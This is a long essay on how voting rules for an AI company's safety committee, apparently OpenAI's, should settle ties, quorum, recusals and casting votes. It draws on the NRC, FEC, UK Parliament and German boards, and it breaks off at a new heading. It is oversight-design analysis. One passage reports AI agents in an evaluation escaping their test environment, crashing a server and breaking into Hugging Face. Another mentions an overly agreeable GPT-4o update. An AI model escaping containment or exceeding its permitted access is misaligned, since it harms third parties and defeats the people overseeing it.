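Christiano's title of Senior Technical Advisor comes from his government job at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office of the US Department of Commerce that evaluates advanced models. The recusal is therefore best read as a promise to stay out of OpenAI matters and model evaluations in that job. If it applied to his work for the Foundation, he would have joined a committee whose business he could not take part in. A drafter can prevent this misreading by naming the body whose decisions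 a member will withdraw from.

Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that Christiano was joining the boards of both the company and the nonprofit, but the Foundation says he is a non-voting observer on the PBC's board. Paragraph 14 of the California memorandum gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have at least one director, besides the SSC's chair, who serves only on the Foundation's board. Christiano appears to meet that requirement if he is only an observer at the PBC.

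The choice of rule also affects whether members with no seat on the PBC's board could block a launch. If the committee has the five members listed above, two of them, Kolter and Christiano, serve only on the Foundation's board, while the other three also sit on the PBC's. Suppose Kolter and Christiano oppose a launch, two of the others support it and the fifth is away. The tie blocks the launch if the PBC needs the committee's approval, but the model ships if the committee has to vote for a halt.

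### What the committee has done with its powers

Kolter gave the most detailed public account of the committee's work in May 2026, when he testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn towards profit. He said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", according to live coverage by Lopatto and Field (2026). Not For Private Gain quotes more of the trial transcript, in which Kolter said the committee had on many other occasions asked for information or more data before its final review. Those requests had also delayed models, he said, and the committee had met no pushback. Six months earlier, he had declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential.

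The testimony is good evidence that the company waits for the committee in practice. If a committee question can delay a model, staff must be treating an unfinished review as a reason to hold the model back, as they would under an approval rule. This also gives a minority influence, since a member who asks for one more test may get a delay that a vote would not have produced. But Kolter spoke of requests, which the company may have no duty to grant. Its past cooperation is weak evidence of what it would do if a launch were worth more or the committee were divided.

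The testimony does not show what the committee's tie rule was. The public record does not show which models the committee delayed, how the members voted, or whether they took a formal vote. If all four wanted a delay, either rule would have produced one. The two rules give different results only when the committee splits and the company has to decide whether to proceed, and no such case is publicly known.

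### How critics and OpenAI assess the committee

The committee's critics think its powers are valuable in principle. OpenAI's first restructuring plan, from December 2024, would have left the nonprofit with no oversight of the company beyond a minority shareholder's rights. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the approval right the most important change from that plan, but warned that the committee's powers were either poorly defined or defined in documents that OpenAI had not released.

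The 2025 statement also raised a concern about incentives. The Foundation holds a warrant that gives it more shares if the PBC's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The group argued that this could push the committee towards speed when caution would be better for the public. If the group is right, the warrant is a further reason for ties to block.

With more evidence available by September 2026, Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI as compliant on the committee's power to require mitigations, citing Kolter's testimony, but only as "presumed compliant" on the approval right. It found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any dedicated staff to help the SSC, whose members are part-time directors. Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, according to Lopatto and Field. The committee therefore appears to depend on the company's employees for most of what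 it knows about a model.

Because of that dependence, it is important that employees feel free to speak. In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the SSC and two other oversight bodies. They argued in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their abrupt dismissals and the company's unclear rules on working with outside experts had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns. The three were also defending their own conduct, so this is one side of a dispute. But if they are right that their former colleagues are afraid, the committee may receive a more reassuring picture of a model than staff would give in private.

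The OpenAI Foundation describes the SSC more favorably, as governing safety and security practices across the organization, and it presented Christiano's appointment as adding someone willing to challenge prevailing assumptions. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously the other committee members took the risks. He also wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that the rest of the world should judge developers by behavior and results it can verify.

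Both accounts can be true, because a committee can be conscientious and get every delay it asks for while its rights in an open dispute with the company remain unclear. But by Christiano's standard of outside verification, the critics have the stronger argument about disclosure. If the SSC split on a launch and the model shipped, nobody outside OpenAI and the regulators' offices could tell whether the company had followed its own rules.

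### Wording the motion

A drafter can remove most of this uncertainty in a few sentences. An approval rule could read:

> The Company shall not release a Covered Model unless the Committee has voted to approve the release. A tied vote, or the absence of a vote, is not approval.

A halt rule could read:

> The Company may release a Covered Model after it has given the Committee a full safety report and the notice period has ended, unless the Committee has voted to halt the release. A tied vote does not halt a release.

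The halt rule needs a notice period because the committee cannot stop a launch it only hears about afterwards. Both rules need a quorum and a definition of a majority.

A company that wants both powers, as the California memorandum seems to provide, should state which one prevails:

> The Committee may halt a release that it has approved. The Company shall not proceed with a release that the Committee has not approved, even if a motion to halt the release has failed.

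With this clause, a tie before launch blocks the model. A tie on a later motion to halt leaves the model available, because the committee has already approved it and no majority has voted to reverse that decision.

The choice between the rules also decides what happens when a committee fails to act for some other reason.

| Event | Approval rule | Halt rule |
|---|---|---|
| Members split 2–2 | Model stays unreleased | Model ships |
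| Too few members attend | Model stays unreleased | Model ships when the notice period ends |
| Members want more data and put off the vote | Model stays unreleased | Model ships when the notice period ends |
| Managers do not tell the committee about the launch | Launch breaks the rule | Launch breaks the rule only if notice was compulsory |
| Managers decide that the rule does not cover the launch | Model ships without a vote | Model ships unless members find out and object in time |

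An approval rule requires the company to bring evidence to the committee and persuade a majority, whereas a halt rule requires members to notice the problem, gather support and vote in time. Part-time directors without their own staff are badly placed to do that, so the less a committee can find out for itself, the stronger the case for an approval rule. The choice also affects informal delays like Kolter's. A request for more data automatically holds up a launch under an approval rule, but under a halt rule it works only if the company chooses to wait.

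The drawback of an approval rule is the number of votes it requires. A company that updates its models every few weeks would have to convene the committee for every update, and members faced with a long list of routine updates may start approving them without reviewing them. One solution is to require approval only where a mistake could do the most harm, such as when a model reaches a new level of dangerous capability or the company wants to weaken an existing safeguard. The committee could still vote to halt anything else.

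### Defining a release and a safety matter

An approval rule has no effect unless something triggers a vote. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was not releasing anything at the time, so a rule that applied only to releases would not have required a vote.

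A committee could still have made some decisions. According to the timeline in Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on June 27 but advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On July 4 the AI agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7, and the agents then attacked Hugging Face. It is not public whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier warnings. OpenAI later put the committee in charge of overseeing the investigation.

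Paragraphs 9 and 11 of the California memorandum might have applied differently here. Paragraph 9 refers to safety practices in developing and deploying models, so the approval right could extend to restarting a risky test. Under paragraph 11, halting a release is only the most severe measure the committee can require, so the members could perhaps have ordered the company to stop the evaluation. But they would have needed to know about the problem and agree by majority, and the test would have continued if they had tied.

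OpenAI has since argued for an earlier checkpoint. In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, the company proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding the behavior its developers want.) A charter could attach a committee vote to that documentation. A broader definition might read:

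> "Release" means giving anyone outside the development team access to a new model, or to a changed model that has greater capabilities or weaker safeguards. Restarting a training run or test after a model has escaped its restrictions counts as a release.

This would cover use by the company's own staff, trials with a few outside testers, and a public launch. It might still miss a change like the overly agreeable GPT-4o update, which did not obviously make the model more capable. A drafter could add any change that noticeably alters how a model treats its users, but many routine updates would then need a vote. A halt rule suits such changes better, particularly if the company can reverse them quickly.

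"Safety matter" is harder to define. The SSC's approval right covers actions "relating to safety and security", and Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets those words. The group wants to know, for example, whether the committee reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon. In his interview with O'Brien, Kolter took a broad view that included cyberattacks, biological weapons, the security of model weights and the effects of chatbots on people's mental health. Managers with a narrower view could treat a new companion feature as an ordinary product decision and launch it without asking the committee.

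The memorandum contains a possible solution. Paragraph 8 forbids the PBC's directors to consider stockholders' financial interests in safety and security issues, and it counts among those issues all actions and decisions that SSC members take in that role. For the purposes of that paragraph, a matter becomes a safety issue once the committee acts on it. A charter could apply the same idea to the approval rule:

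> The Company shall notify the Committee of every planned release. A matter is a safety matter if the chair or any two members declare it to be one.

The clause lets two members bring a matter before the committee because, if a majority were required, that vote could also tie. If four members split 2–2 on whether a launch was a safety matter, the motion would fail, the approval rule would not apply, and the model would ship.

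## Setting the committee's size, quorum and voting threshold

Adding a fifth member to a four-member safety committee that keeps splitting 2–2 doesn't rule out ties, because a vacancy, an abstention or a recusal (withdrawal from a vote because of a conflict of interest) can still leave only four votes.

If each of the five members independently misses one meeting in ten, exactly four will attend about a third of meetings. If members are right 80% of the time, four of them split 2–2 on about 15% of models, so roughly one meeting in twenty ends in a tie. A committee of four with perfect attendance would tie three times as often. A vacancy on a five-seat committee leaves four members, which removes most of the benefit of having a fifth.

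### Odd and even committees

An extra member can make a committee less likely to act. *Odd or Even* (2009) compares small assemblies that differ by one member and shows that odd-sized ones are more likely to pass proposals when passage needs a majority of all members. Data on US appellate courts from 1940 to 1984 support this result. The same pattern appears if a release needs a majority of the votes cast and independent members are right 80% of the time:

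| Members voting | Approvals needed | Safe models released | Unsafe models released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 89.6% | 10.4% |
| 4 | 3 | 81.9% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 3 | 94.2% | 5.8% |

If a release needs the committee's approval, adding a fourth member makes the committee more cautious and adding a fifth makes it more permissive. The effects are reversed if a release goes ahead unless the committee votes to halt it, because a fourth member then makes the release harder to stop.

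A related problem is the "quorum paradox", in which a partly assembled committee can become less likely to reach the full committee's decision as more members arrive. Felsenthal (1991), in *Averting the quorum paradox*, suggests breaking ties at random when an even number of members attend and a simple majority decides. A coin toss would make odd and even committees behave more alike, but it gives equal weight to an unsafe release and a needless delay, so it does not suit a company that thinks the unsafe release is 50 times as bad.

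Research on company boards generally supports odd numbers, but it provides little evidence about ties. Deng, Gao and Liu (2012) found that firms with even-sized boards had weaker operating performance and a lower Tobin's Q, a measure of a firm's market value relative to its assets. He and Luo (2018), in *Agency Problems in Firms with an Even Number of Directors*, cite that result and add evidence from Chinese listed companies from 2004 to 2013. About 17.7% of the boards had an even number of directors. Those boards met less often, their members missed more meetings, and their companies' loans to related firms were about 14% higher than the average for companies with odd boards.

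Ties are unlikely to explain much of this, since independent directors in China dissent in fewer than 1% of votes. He and Luo believe that a controlling shareholder who expects no dissent has little reason to avoid an even number, so an even board is a sign of weak oversight rather than its cause. They do not recommend banning even boards. *The Even-Odd Nature of Audit Committees and Corporate Earnings Quality* found that US companies with odd-numbered audit committees were less likely to restate their accounts, but this is also a correlation. An odd number is a sensible choice for a safety committee because it makes ties rarer, but a drafter should not expect it to make the members more diligent.

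### Counting a majority when members are missing

In 2004 the Philippine Senate voted on a resolution to indict a controversial figure for fraud. Nine senators voted in favor, none voted against and nine abstained. The minority bloc that had introduced the resolution declared victory, but the Senate President ruled that nine votes and nine abstentions made a tie, so the resolution failed. Vermeule (2005), in *Absolute Voting Rules*, interprets the ruling as a switch from counting votes cast to counting members, which protected the majority bloc. If a committee's charter states which of the two to count, the chair cannot choose after seeing the votes.

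Suppose one member of a five-member committee recuses and leaves the room, another stays but abstains, and the other three vote 2–1.

| A majority of | Number counted | Votes needed | Approval rule, 2–1 for release | Halt rule, 2–1 for halting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes cast | 3 | 2 | Model ships | Release stops |
| Members present | 4 | 3 | Model stays unreleased | Model ships |
| Members who have not recused | 4 | 3 | Model stays unreleased | Model ships |
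| All members | 5 | 3 | Model stays unreleased | Model ships |

Unless the threshold is based on votes cast, all three voters must agree before the committee can act, so any one of them can secure the default outcome.

Leaving the recused member out of the count makes no difference here, because a majority of four and a majority of five are both three. With two recusals it would matter, because a majority of the remaining three is two. In *Lewis v. University of Pittsburgh*, five of the eight available judges on a ten-judge federal appeals court voted for a rehearing by the full court. The request failed because the rule required a majority of all ten.

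The First Circuit, another federal appeals court, avoids this problem by counting only judges who are not disqualified, provided they make up a majority of the court's active judges. A safety committee could use the same test. A recusal would then not count as a vote for the default, and a committee that had lost most of its members to conflicts of interest could not act. Members who abstain should still be counted, because they are free to choose a side.

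Whether a majority is counted from the members voting or from all members can matter more than the size of the majority required. Vermeule gives the example of a 100-member body with a quorum of 51. If only 51 members attend and all of them vote, a simple majority is 26 and a two-thirds majority is 34, whereas a majority of all members is 51. Counting only those present lets a well-organized minority win when its opponents are away. Suppose two members of a safety committee want to release a model and three do not, but two of the three are traveling. The supporters can win 2–1 at a meeting of three, although they would lose 3–2 if everyone attended.

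The full committee may be able to reverse the decision when it next meets, but Vermeule points out that some decisions are hard to reverse in practice, such as those that reveal information to the public. Members who disliked the original decision may also dislike overturning it, so the vote to reverse can tie and fail. Both problems apply to a model that customers are already using.

A surprise halt does less damage than a surprise release, because the full committee can lift the halt at its next meeting. A cautious drafter should therefore require a majority of all members to approve a release, but only a majority of those present, which is the Delaware default, to halt one.

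### Staying away to prevent a vote

Members who expect to lose a vote can sometimes prevent it by leaving the committee without a quorum. During a redistricting dispute in the Texas legislature, one chamber had 150 members and needed 100 for a quorum. The majority party held 88 seats, so when 51 dissenters walked out, the chamber could not act. According to Vermeule, the political damage from such an obvious tactic soon brought them back. A company's safety committee meets in private, so its members would face less pressure to return.

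A walkout helps a release's opponents under an approval rule and its supporters under a halt rule. Suppose a committee of five under a halt rule has a quorum of four, and three members want to halt a launch. If the other two stay away, the three cannot meet quorum and the model ships, even though they are a majority of the whole committee. With a quorum of three, they could vote 3–0 to halt it.

The quorum for a vote to halt a release should not exceed the number of votes required. If three votes are enough, a quorum of four does nothing except let two supporters of the release block the vote by staying away. Under an approval rule, the same quorum lets two opponents block a release, much as requiring four approvals would. A company that wants two opponents to have that power should write it as a voting threshold, so that they have to attend and vote no.

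A member can also attend but refuse to vote. Until 1890, the US House of Representatives counted its quorum by votes cast, so members could break the quorum by staying silent. Speaker Thomas Reed ended the practice by counting every member present. An equivalent rule for a safety committee would count everyone who joins the call toward the quorum, whether or not they vote.

### The tie over Yucca Mountain

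In 2011 a recusal produced a tie at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has five seats. The Department of Energy had applied to build a nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and the Obama administration wanted to withdraw the application. In June 2010 the NRC's licensing board refused to allow the withdrawal, holding that only Congress could stop the review (Northey, 2011, *Confusion reigns in wake of deadlocked NRC's Yucca vote*). The department appealed to the commissioners. Commissioner George Apostolakis had recused himself, and the other four split 2–2.

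On September 9, 2011, more than 14 months after the board's ruling, the commission announced the result. According to an NRC notice to a federal court, the commission was "evenly divided on whether to take the affirmative action of overturning or upholding" the ruling. Neither side had the third vote it needed, so the ruling stood and the application remained pending.

The project stopped anyway. The NRC's *Second Notice of Underlying Decision in Case* records that, in the same order, the commissioners directed the licensing board to finish its case management by the end of the fiscal year, three weeks away. Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *NRC allows closure of Yucca waste dump* treated the order as permission for the administration to continue closing the project. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC terminates Yucca Mountain proceeding* objected that the chairman, Gregory Jaczko, had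 suspended the work without a decision by the full commission.

In August 2013 a federal appeals court ordered the agency to resume the review, ruling that it could not ignore a statutory duty while it still had money for the work. The side favored by the tied vote had therefore waited almost two years for the result the tie was supposed to give it.

The same thing could happen after a tied vote on a model. The approval rule might keep the model unreleased while managers reassigned its testers, leaving nobody to produce the evidence for a second vote. A charter should therefore specify what staff must do after a tie, such as keeping the review open and the test team in place until the committee votes again.

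### The Federal Election Commission

The US Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, has six seats, and no party may hold more than three. Policymaking and enforcement actions need at least four votes, according to *Federal Election Commission*, a Congressional Research Service report (Garrett, 2023), so the parties have to cooperate to act. A 3–3 vote on a complaint results in no enforcement, which means three votes are enough to protect the accused campaign.

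The same threshold works against a campaign that asks for an advisory opinion about whether it may do something, because a tie denies the campaign the assurance it wanted. Since a single threshold can favor regulated groups in one kind of vote and disappoint them in another, a drafter should check the effect of a tie on each kind of decision the committee makes.

Party-line deadlocks had become more common before the agency stopped functioning in 2025, according to IVN (2026). Former commissioners disagree about the cause. In The New York Times' *The Senate confirmed three people to the Federal Election Commission*, Caroline Hunter, a Republican, attributed frequent stalemates to the agency's bipartisan structure. Ellen Weintraub, a Democrat, and Trevor Potter, a Republican, blamed some Republican commissioners' lack of interest in applying the law to candidates of either party. If Weintraub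 and Potter are right, the blocking votes protected a general preference for less enforcement rather than one party's candidates. The four-vote rule favors less enforcement under either explanation.

When the Federal Election Commission (FEC) dismisses a complaint because its commissioners deadlocked, the complainant can challenge the dismissal in court. In *DCCC v. FEC* (1987), the federal appeals court in Washington required commissioners who had blocked a case against the advice of the agency's lawyers to explain why. It later treated such commissioners as the controlling group and their reasons as the agency's. But in *CREW v. FEC* (2018), the court held that it could not review a dismissal based on prosecutorial discretion, so blocking commissioners could avoid review by citing it. A company could likewise require reasons from whichever half of its committee wins a tie. Under a halt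 rule, where a tie lets the model ship, the members who voted to ship it would have to explain why their colleagues' objections were not enough.

The FEC now cannot tie on enforcement because it has too few members to vote. Greenwood (2026) reports in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* that the agency lost its quorum in the spring of 2025 and that only two commissioners, both Democrats, remained on December 2, 2026. More than 300 cases were waiting, and nearly a third of them were approaching the five-year statute of limitations. The law stays in force, and the agency can enforce it once the quorum returns (Garrett, 2025), but this does not help in cases that have expired by then.

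Even a lawsuit may not get the FEC to act when it lacks a quorum. When a political group, Senate Majority PAC, sued over the agency's alleged delay in handling a complaint, the agency answered with a *Notice of Lack of Quorum* (2026). The law firm Perkins Coie lists the powers the commission would regain with a quorum, including the power to defend itself in court.

On December 1 a Senate committee advanced two Republican nominees, whose confirmation would bring the commission to four members. Because the threshold would still be four votes, every enforcement action would then need a unanimous vote. A fixed number of votes becomes harder to reach as seats empty. If a safety committee needs a fixed number of votes to halt a model's launch, and the launch date is already set, an unfilled seat can therefore help the model's supporters as much as the statute of limitations helps an accused campaign.

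### Supermajorities and reserved matters

If a release needs four votes out of five, any two members can block it, even for different reasons. Whether a company should set the threshold that high depends on the risk and on the members' accuracy, as the earlier calculations showed.

A threshold's effect also depends on which members it counts. The US Senate approves a treaty by two thirds of the senators present, so a senator who attends but abstains makes approval harder, while an absent senator does not. In each house of India's parliament, most constitutional amendments need both a majority of the total membership and two thirds of the members present and voting. On a safety committee of five, that double test would allow a release on a 3–1 vote but block it at 3–2 or 2–0. It would prevent two members from approving a release when attendance is poor, and one absence would obstruct a release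 less than it would under a rule requiring four approvals.

Joint ventures often give a veto to a particular owner instead. Suppose one owner holds 60% of a venture and appoints three directors, while the other holds 40% and appoints two. The larger owner wins every ordinary vote, but the smaller owner can protect itself with a list of reserved matters that need its consent, such as issuing new shares, borrowing above a certain amount or entering a new line of business.

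Requiring four votes out of five would also protect the smaller owner at first. But if the larger owner later appointed two more directors and the threshold stayed at four, its five directors could act alone. A reserved matter would still protect the smaller owner because it requires that owner's consent, however many directors vote. The six corporate actions that need the OpenAI Foundation's written approval are reserved matters.

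A safety committee could reserve the riskiest releases in the same way, by requiring a majority that includes at least one member with no seat on the company's own board. This veto is weak if only one member qualifies, because that person's illness blocks a release and managers need to persuade only that person to overcome the veto. Naming two eligible members and requiring the consent of either makes illness less likely to block a release, but it also makes the veto easier to overcome because managers can choose whom to persuade.

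### Letting two members halt a release for a limited time

A majority can ignore a warning without giving a reason. Vermeule argues that submajority rules, which let a minority force a result, can make the majority explain its decision publicly. At the US Supreme Court, four of the nine justices can put a case on the docket. Minorities on some congressional committees can call witnesses or demand information from the executive branch. In these examples, the minority chooses a question the majority must address, but the majority usually still decides the answer.

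A safety committee could adopt a similar rule:

> Any two members may halt a release for up to 14 days by stating their reasons in writing. The Company shall answer in writing before the halt ends. The Committee may lift the halt early only after it has received the answer. The halt ends after 14 days unless the Committee votes to extend it.

This would work alongside an approval rule, so if the committee approved a release 3–2, the two dissenters could still get a two-week delay and a written answer. Because Delaware's statute does not mention lower thresholds, a company there might write the clause as a limit on its own right to release the model rather than as a committee decision.

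The usual objection to submajority rules is that the majority will reverse the result. Vermeule replies that other rules can protect the minority's decision, or that a body can use submajority rules only for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as disclosing information. A halt needs protection from other rules, since a majority could otherwise lift it within minutes. The company's written answer is more like a disclosure, because a later vote can't take away what members learned by reading it.

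A more serious objection for an AI company is that two members who oppose all releases could halt each model in turn, or renew a halt every two weeks. The time limit considerably reduces the harm they could do. Suppose five independent members are each right 80% of the time, 5% of models are unsafe, and releasing an unsafe model is 50 times as bad as holding back a safe one. The harm from holding back a safe model is again D. Suppose also that a two-week delay does 0.2D of harm and that tests during the halt settle whether the model is safe.

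| Who can halt a release for two weeks | Safe models halted | Unsafe models halted | Expected loss per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any three members | 5.8% | 94.2% | 0.16D |
| Any two members | 26.3% | 99.3% | 0.07D |
| Two members who halt every release | 100% | 100% | 0.19D |

When members use the two-member rule honestly, it cuts the expected loss by more than half, even though it delays about a quarter of safe models. If a faction uses the rule to halt every model, the loss is slightly higher than under majority halts. If the faction could also renew its halts until each safe model had lost all its value, the loss would be 0.95D. Renewals should therefore be the drafter's main concern. A charter can allow one two-member halt per release and require a majority for any extension, with an exception for evidence that did not exist when the first halt began.

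Other limits have drawbacks. An annual cap on each member's halts would discourage frivolous ones, but a member might save the last one for a later model and let a doubtful release pass. Requiring the two members to come from different owners or appointing bodies would make it harder for one faction to control the process, but it would also stop two colleagues from calling a halt when they had independently found the same fault. Requiring written reasons has fewer drawbacks. They help the full board see when a member objects to every model on the same grounds and when the company keeps giving the same inadequate answer.

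### When the committee cannot agree on new members

Adding or replacing members does not help if the committee cannot agree on whom to appoint. *Deadlock on the Board* (Donaldson, Malenko and Piacentino, 2020) shows that this kind of disagreement can block action even on a board with an odd number of seats. In its model, directors vote by majority on whether to replace an existing policy with an alternative, knowing that another alternative will arrive later. They all value a policy's quality, which ranges from 0 to 1. Each also gets a private benefit *b* from policies of a favored type, and the next alternative is of that type with probability *p*.

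A director who adopts a good policy today gains from its quality but makes it harder to replace later with a personal favorite. If no majority shares the same preference, the board keeps a policy of quality *v*₀ and rejects a better one of quality *v*₁ when

*pb* ≥ 1/δ + (*v*₀ + *v*₁)/2,

where δ is the weight that directors give to the future. All of them may agree that the alternative is better and still vote it down.

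With five directors, *p* can be at most one fifth. If δ is 1 and the two policies have qualities of 0.2 and 0.6, *b* must be at least 7, or seven times the value of the best possible policy. If δ is 5, the minimum falls to 3. The mechanism therefore works only if directors have strong private preferences or expect to stay for a long time. It seems more plausible for choosing a chief executive than for judging one model's test results. Donaldson and colleagues cite Uber's search for a chief executive in 2017, when some people reportedly believed that former chief executive Travis Kalanick wanted a weak successor so that he could return.

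In the model, giving directors some influence over appointments can also reduce deadlock, because a director who expects to have allies later has less need to block a good policy now. Too much influence lets the directors' private preferences take over the board. But somebody always gets the seat in the model, which is not guaranteed when the directors have to agree on the appointment.

OpenAI's nonprofit board began 2023 with nine directors. Three left during the year, and the other six reportedly could not agree on replacements. In November four of those six, the smallest possible majority, removed Sam Altman as chief executive. The three vacancies had lowered the number of votes needed from five to four. On a full board, at least one of the new directors would have had to join them. Altman returned within days, after most of the staff had threatened to leave.

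An empty seat on a safety committee can favor one side. If a release needs three approvals from a five-seat committee, a vacancy helps members who oppose releases, because supporters have one fewer person who could provide the third approval. If a halt needs three votes, a vacancy instead helps members who want to ship. A charter can reduce the incentive to leave seats empty by setting a deadline for the committee to fill a vacancy and, if the committee misses it, passing the appointment to someone outside the committee.

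## Giving someone a casting vote

A company that does not want the default to settle a 2–2 split can give somebody a casting vote. The holder is usually the chair, who may have a second vote to break a tie or may vote only when there is a tie. Two owners with equal numbers of directors sometimes appoint an independent director instead, whose vote decides when the two blocs disagree. Some bodies fix in advance how the holder must use the casting vote, so that a tie has the same result whoever is in the chair.

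Giving the chair a second vote to break ties helps the side the chair has already joined. On a committee of four, the chair needs one ally to win, while the chair's opponents need all three other votes. If the chair votes only in ties, neither side has that advantage at the start, and the vote helps whichever side persuades the chair. Giving the casting vote to an independent director has much the same effect, except that an owner with more say over the appointment may gain an advantage before any debate begins. A fixed rule for ties helps the members who prefer the result it prescribes.

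A casting vote changes the outcome of a tie only when its holder votes against the default. Under an approval rule, a tie already blocks the release, so a casting vote matters only when its holder uses it to release the model. Adding one as an extra precaution therefore makes releases easier. Under a halt rule, a tie lets the release go ahead, so a casting vote matters only when its holder uses it to stop the release.

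How much harm a casting vote does depends on whether it brings in new evidence. Suppose again that four independent members are each right 80% of the time, 5% of models are unsafe, holding back a safe model does harm D, and releasing an unsafe one does harm 50D.

| What settles a 2–2 split | Safe models released | Unsafe models released | Expected loss per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tie blocks the release | 81.9% | 2.7% | 0.24D |
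| The chair, one of the four, votes again | 89.6% | 10.4% | 0.36D |
| A fifth person with separate evidence, also right 80% of the time | 94.2% | 5.8% | 0.20D |

Giving the chair a second vote works less well than letting a tie block release, because the chair's opinion is already part of the 2–2 split. Counting it twice makes the committee exactly as accurate as a committee of three. Even a chair who is right 90% of the time should not be able to release this company's models on a tie. If that chair and one colleague vote to ship and the other two object, the model still has a 2.3% chance of being unsafe, just above the 2% break-even point.

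A fifth person does better only if they are right more than about 72% of the time. If 30% of the models were unsafe, the required accuracy would be about 96%. A fifth person who reads the same ambiguous test report as the other four adds much less than the table suggests.

### Company rules in Britain and Germany

British law gives the chair of many private companies a casting vote by default. The *Model Articles for Private Companies Limited by Shares*, which apply unless a company replaces them with its own rules, give it to the chairman "or other director chairing the meeting", so the vote passes to someone else when the chair is away. Suppose a five-director board would reject a launch 3–2, with the chair opposed. If the chair is ill and a supporter of the launch chairs the meeting, the remaining four directors split 2–2 and the supporter's casting vote approves the launch.

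Under the same article, the chair has no casting vote if the company's rules exclude them from the quorum or the vote, for example because of a conflict of interest. If nobody else can use the casting vote, a tied proposal fails as usual, so a company with a casting vote still needs a default.

Germany uses the chair's second vote to settle disputes between shareholders and employees. The Federal Law Gazette's *Act on the Co-determination of Employees* (1976), usually called the Codetermination Act, covers companies with more than 2,000 employees, except some exempt organizations and the coal and steel companies that have their own law. It gives both sides equal numbers of seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the executives. Each side has six, eight or ten seats, depending on the size of the workforce.

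The shareholders' advantage comes from the way the board elects its chair. In the first round, a candidate needs votes from two thirds of all members, or 14 on a board of 20, so neither side can elect a chair alone. If nobody reaches two thirds, the shareholders' members choose the chair in a second round and the employees' members choose the vice-chair. The shareholders' members can then elect the same candidate the employees' members rejected in the first round.

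If a vote is tied, the board has to vote again on the same subject, and the chair can use the extra vote only if that vote is also tied. The vice-chair never has an extra vote. An absent chair can still cast the extra vote in writing, which prevents the employees' side from winning just because the chair missed the meeting.

On a board of 20, the second vote thus lets the shareholder representatives win an ordinary vote by 11 to 10 if they all vote together. The employees still have more power than they would with nine seats, because they win if they stay together and one shareholder representative changes sides or abstains.

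The Act makes the shareholders wait longer for the chair's second vote when the board appoints or dismisses executives. The first ballot requires two thirds of the members' votes. If it fails, a committee of four, with two members from each side, has a month to propose a candidate, and the board then votes by a majority of all its members. The chair gets a second vote only if that ballot also fails and the board holds another.

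Nobody can easily count how often chairs use this power, because the Act does not require companies to report it and supervisory boards meet in private. A count would also miss the occasions when labor representatives gave way because they expected to lose. One public example came on May 23, 2024, when the supervisory board of the industrial group Thyssenkrupp voted on whether to sell 20% of the steel division to the Czech billionaire Daniel Kretinsky. The board has ten members from each side, according to the company. Steitz and Burger (2024) reported in *Thyssenkrupp board approves partial sale of steel unit to billionaire Kretinsky* that the labor representatives voted against the sale, and it passed because the vote of the chair, Siegfried Russwurm, counted twice.

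Coal and steel companies that come under the separate law follow a different rule. According to the union IG Metall, their boards have equal numbers from the two sides plus a neutral member, who serves as chair. Each side has to persuade somebody it does not control, whereas a shareholder at a company like Thyssenkrupp can usually predict the result of a tie before the meeting starts.

### How the UK Parliament settles equal votes

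The Speaker of the House of Commons chairs its debates and votes only in a tie, but by convention has almost no choice about how to vote. The convention is named after John Evelyn Denison, Speaker from 1857 to 1872. In July 1862 members tied on whether to reject an amendment from the House of Lords, and Denison supported the bill as the Commons had passed it. A later Speaker, quoted in Hansard (1976), the official record of debates, treated that ruling as binding when the same kind of tie occurred.

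The Parliament of Australia's *The Speaker's vote* sets out the principles. The Speaker votes for further discussion where possible. Otherwise, no proposal should pass without a majority, and a tied amendment should leave the bill as it is. Under this convention, a bill can proceed after a tie at an early stage but is defeated by a tie on its final passage.

Observers can mistake a casting vote for support of the government. In July 1974, the Speaker and a deputy gave casting votes that happened to suit ministers, and reports said they had sided with the government. According to Hansard (1974), the Speaker replied that they had voted for the bill as it came from committee and would have voted against government amendments in the same way. *Casting the Deciding Vote in British Columbia's 43rd Parliament* recounts how, in 2025, a committee chair in that legislature used casting votes to defeat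 all the proposed amendments to two bills, including one from a minister.

On April 3, 2019, the Commons split 310–310 on Labour member Hilary Benn's plan to hold another round of votes on Brexit options. It was the first tie in a major vote since 1993, according to the Institute for Government. Speaker John Bercow used his casting vote against the plan, on the principle that "important decisions should not be taken except by a majority" (City A.M., *Speaker John Bercow delivers casting vote in historic tie*).

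The House of Lords settles tied votes without a casting vote. Under its standing order, given in House of Lords' *Equality of votes* (2025), the House may reject or amend a bill, regulations or other subordinate legislation only if a majority votes to do so. Any other motion fails unless a majority supports it.

The two Houses treat most ties on bills alike, but a tie on third reading, the last stage, defeats a bill in the Commons and lets it continue in the Lords. In effect, the Commons applies an approval rule to the final decision and the Lords applies a halt rule. The Lords' rule suits a second chamber because most bills there already have the support of an elected majority in the Commons. A model usually reaches a safety committee with no comparable vote behind it, only a recommendation from the staff who built it.

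A safety committee could copy the Commons convention by requiring its chair to vote for more testing when a motion to test is tied, and against release when the final motion is tied. The rule on amendments needs more care, because always keeping the existing safety plan after a tie would stop worried members from strengthening a safeguard as well as managers from weakening one.

### The casting vote at Renault–Nissan

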